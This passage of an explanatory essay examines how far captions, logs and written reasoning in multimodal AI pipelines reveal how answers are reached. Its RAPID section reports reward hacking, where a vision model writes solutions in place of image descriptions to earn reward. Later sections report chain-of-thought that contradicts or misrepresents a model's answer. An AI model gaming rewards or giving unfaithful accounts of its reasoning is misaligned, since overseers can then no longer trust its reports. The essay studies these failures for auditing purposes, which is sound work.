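Many pipelines have more than one route from the image to the answer, which complicates the test. In the Socratic captioning system, CLIP scores the finished captions against the photograph. If an auditor changed "dining room" to "library" in GPT-3's prompt, GPT-3 might write several captions about libraries, but CLIP might score them all too low to be chosen. The final caption would then hardly change, even though GPT-3 had used the edited word. In Visual ChatGPT, the controller could respond to an edited caption by sending the original file to another expert, so an auditor would have to record the later calls too.

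### What people learned by correcting a pipeline

*On Human Intellect and Machine Failures* (Nushi, Kamar and colleagues, 2016) applied this kind of test to a captioning pipeline with a similar layout years before Socratic Models. A visual detector listed words for the picture, a language model wrote 500 likely captions from those words without access to the picture, and a reranker chose the caption that fitted the picture best. Paid online workers corrected the output of one component at a time. The researchers then ran the rest of the system on the corrected output and had workers judge the new captions.

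Before any corrections, workers found the captions for 57.8% of 1,000 images satisfactory. Correcting the detector improved the system by 18%, correcting the language model by 3% and correcting the reranker by 27%. The system's designers had assumed that a better detector would help more than a better reranker, and they could not easily have learned otherwise by reading the outputs.

One picture showed a teddy bear wearing glasses, and the detector wrongly included "computer" in its word list. Anyone reading the list would have blamed the detector, but the caption got worse when workers removed the word. The language model assigned a low probability to a teddy bear in glasses, so it wrote about a person instead.

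Several components could also contribute to one error. In another case, the system mentioned a blender that wasn't in the picture. The detector had given "blender" a fairly low score of 0.57, the language model had written an implausible sentence around it, and the reranker had picked that sentence. The word list made each step visible but didn't show which one to fix.

Nushi and colleagues note that their method requires components whose inputs and outputs people can interpret, which is a practical argument for text. But they didn't compare people with and without the intermediate text. A brief search found no study of whether logs help people locate errors in a multimodal pipeline. The benefit is plausible, but Zeng and colleagues asserted it without testing users.

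### Answers that owe little to the picture

Listing what is in the picture in the prompt can have little effect on the output. In the Concadia test, GPT-3 wrote captions about as well from the article alone as it did with the list added, and Zeng and colleagues found a similarly small effect on descriptions.

| What GPT-3 received | CIDEr for captions | CIDEr for descriptions |
|---|---|---|
| Article text and detected objects | 38.9 | 22.6 |
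| Article text only | 40.1 | 20.6 |

The small loss for descriptions is the more surprising result, because a description is meant to replace the image. Even without the image, GPT-3 beat the model that Kreiss and colleagues trained for the task.

Zeng and colleagues suggest that the captions may closely follow the article text, or that GPT-3's training data may have included some of these Wikipedia pages. In either case, GPT-3 could write a good caption with little information from CLIP. Someone reading the full prompt could easily overestimate how much its sentence about the objects in the image had contributed to the caption.

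These averages don't prove that GPT-3 ignored the objects, because the list may have improved some captions and made others worse. To find out, an auditor would have to compare the two versions of each caption, as in the coffee example. PICa scored 30.1% with an empty caption, so some of its correct answers with a real caption may not have depended on that caption.

Visual ChatGPT could even invent the content of a picture, so its prompt included a reminder to use tools. If ChatGPT described a new upload without first calling a captioner or another expert that returned information about it, the description had to come from the conversation or from guesswork. Because the interface was text, a developer could find such cases simply by searching the log for missing calls.

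The user saw less than someone reading the log. In the same reminder, Wu and colleagues told ChatGPT that only it could see its thoughts and the tools' observations, so it should repeat anything important in its final reply. A readable log is little help to someone who sees only that reply, which may leave out evidence or add to it.

### When a caption turned into a solution

RAPID rewarded the vision model for captions that led to right answers, which also created a new way for the text to be misleading. Gou and colleagues observed reward hacking, in which a model earns the reward without doing what its developers intended. The vision model began to solve the problem itself instead of describing the image. The text-only reasoner could then copy the solution, which earned the vision model the reward.

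The text was still readable and still largely determined the answer. But it no longer described the picture, so a person comparing the two would have had less to check. The share of texts that contained a caption fell rapidly during training without a penalty, but stayed above 95% for most of the run with one.

The penalty of 0.1 looks too small to matter next to a reward of 1, but its effect depends on the rewards for the other texts about the same question:

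- If all four texts lead to the right answer and one has no caption, the rewards are 1, 1, 1 and 0.9. The text without a caption gets an advantage of about −1.73, so training strongly discourages it.
- If only two lead to the right answer and one of those has no caption, the rewards are 1, 0.9, 0 and 0. The text without a caption gets about +0.89, so training still encourages it, though less than the proper caption at +1.10.

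The penalty therefore works best on questions the system already answers reliably. On harder questions, the system can still benefit from solving the problem without describing the image.

The check for a caption is also limited. The vision model itself is prompted with a few examples to check whether its text contains a caption, but not whether the caption is true or complete. A text with a poor caption and a full solution could presumably pass.

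There is some evidence that the descriptions improved. Gou and colleagues had GPT-4o compare captions from versions of the 3B model with and without this training, and told it to disregard any problem-solving. GPT-4o preferred the trained model's captions on every dataset, and human judges supported the finding. But the result depended on the reasoner used in training: with a weaker reasoner, the captions became too long and even included wrong solutions.

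In normal use, RAPID's reasoner receives a tentative solution as well as the caption. When Gou and colleagues included that solution during caption training, the reasoner tended to rely on it and ignore the caption. The same could happen after training, so an auditor who changed only the caption might see no effect because the answer was also in the tentative solution.

### Written reasoning when the image is still available

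An end-to-end model can also write out its reasoning, and the result often looks like a pipeline's log. But the model still has the image's vectors when it writes its answer, so it can describe a red jacket in its reasoning and base its answer on something else in the picture. The equation for a text-only link therefore no longer applies.

Sometimes a model's written reasoning contradicts its answer. *On Robustness and Chain-of-Thought Consistency of RL-Finetuned VLMs* (2026) used a language model to check for such cases, such as reasoning that concludes B followed by a final answer of C. In one case it includes, the final answer was correct although the reasoning pointed to a different one, so a test that marks only final answers would count it as a success. Agreement between the reasoning and the answer is weaker evidence of how the model reached its answer than disagreement is, because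 a model could settle on an answer first and write reasoning to match.

A stronger test changes the image. *Counterfactual Tests for Measuring Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness in Visual Language Models* (2026) removes one object, such as a backpack, from a picture. It then measures how much the model's answer probabilities change, using total variation distance as in the log-editing example, and checks whether the model's explanation for either picture mentions the object.

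Faithful explanations should mention an object, such as a backpack, more often when removing it changes the probabilities a lot. The main score is the correlation, over all picture pairs, between the size of the change and whether the explanation mentions the object. Listing every object each time doesn't raise the score, because mentions that never vary can't correlate with the size of the change.

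The researchers also used a simpler score, which counts a failure only when the model's top answer changes and neither explanation mentions the object. This score is often close to perfect simply because removing an object rarely changes the top answer. If the answer changes in 5 of 100 pairs, a model whose explanations never mention the object still scores 95%.

Researchers tested eight open models on about 5,300 picture pairs. Written reasoning didn't reliably track the evidence that affected the answers. It could leave out an object whose removal changed the answer probabilities a lot, and mention one that hardly mattered. As a control, the researchers ran pictures through the same editing software without removing anything. The probabilities changed less, so the software alone doesn't explain the result. However, a manual check of 141 cases found that the edit and its description were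 correct in only 87.9%.

Explanations written after the answer matched the changes better than reasoning written before it, even though only the earlier reasoning could have influenced the answer. This is probably because a model that has already answered can concentrate on the objects that support its choice, while step-by-step reasoning covers more of the scene. The test measures whether the text mentions the right evidence, which doesn't establish whether the text produced the answer. The researchers switched off the models' built-in reasoning modes where they could, so the results may not apply to the long reasoning of models such as o3.

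The same picture edit would be easier to interpret in a text-only pipeline. If removing the backpack left the caption identical, the removal could not have affected the answer, and any change in the answer would be due to chance. If the caption changed, the auditor could put the old caption back and see whether the old answer returned.

Accuracy isn't a good guide to faithfulness either. *When to Call an Apple Red* (2026) describes models that score well on perception but poorly on faithfulness, a pattern other researchers have called "seeing but lying". It also points out that when every question has a correct answer, it can be difficult to tell unfaithful reasoning from failure on a hard question.

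### Right words, wrong part of the picture

Another approach examines the model's internal attention instead of its written reasoning. In *VIGOR*, Chen, Li and Peng (2026) took 1,000 images and marked the regions that support each of 3,011 concepts, such as colours, objects and actions. They gave 26 open models each image with a caption and measured which parts of the image each model weighted most heavily when it processed a word. For "traffic lights", most of the weight should fall on the traffic lights in the image.

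The text often didn't show what the system was doing. In the model that scored best, the most heavily weighted point fell inside the correct region 38.7% of the time, compared with 5.7% for random maps. Further training to point out objects in images raised this score by at most 0.4 points in the three models tested.

Chen and colleagues also had eight models write their own captions to test whether better captions came with better-placed attention. The correlation was weak (r = 0.176).

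| Model family | CIDEr of its captions | Most heavily weighted point in the correct region |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL (3 models) | 46.6 to 49.4 | 40.4% to 44.0% |
| InternVL3.5 (3 models) | 54.2 to 61.3 | 50.3% to 53.2% |
| Gemma 3 (2 models) | 34.1 to 36.9 | 49.8% to 50.7% |

The Gemma models had the lowest caption scores but better-placed attention than the Qwen models. The correlation between attention and caption scores is very uncertain because it comes from only eight models in three families, and a standard 95% interval runs from about −0.6 to 0.8. CIDEr, the caption score, is also a poor measure of correctness. When Chen and colleagues compared attention with scores on tests for invented content, the correlation was much stronger, at 0.70 across 16 models.

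Attention maps can also be unfaithful, because a model may give weight to a region without using it for the answer, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge. Other ways of tracing the evidence gave different scores. The study therefore gives reason to doubt that a correct caption is based on the right evidence, but it can't establish what evidence the model used.

The same doubt applies to pipelines, because their captioners are neural networks too. In RAPID, the captioner is an end-to-end model. It could write "traffic lights" based only on a road junction and a line of waiting cars. If the lights happened to be there, the log would be correct but would not show how weak the evidence was. An auditor can edit the words to see how they affect the answer, but finding out which pixels led to them requires the same imperfect methods that researchers use on end-to-end models.
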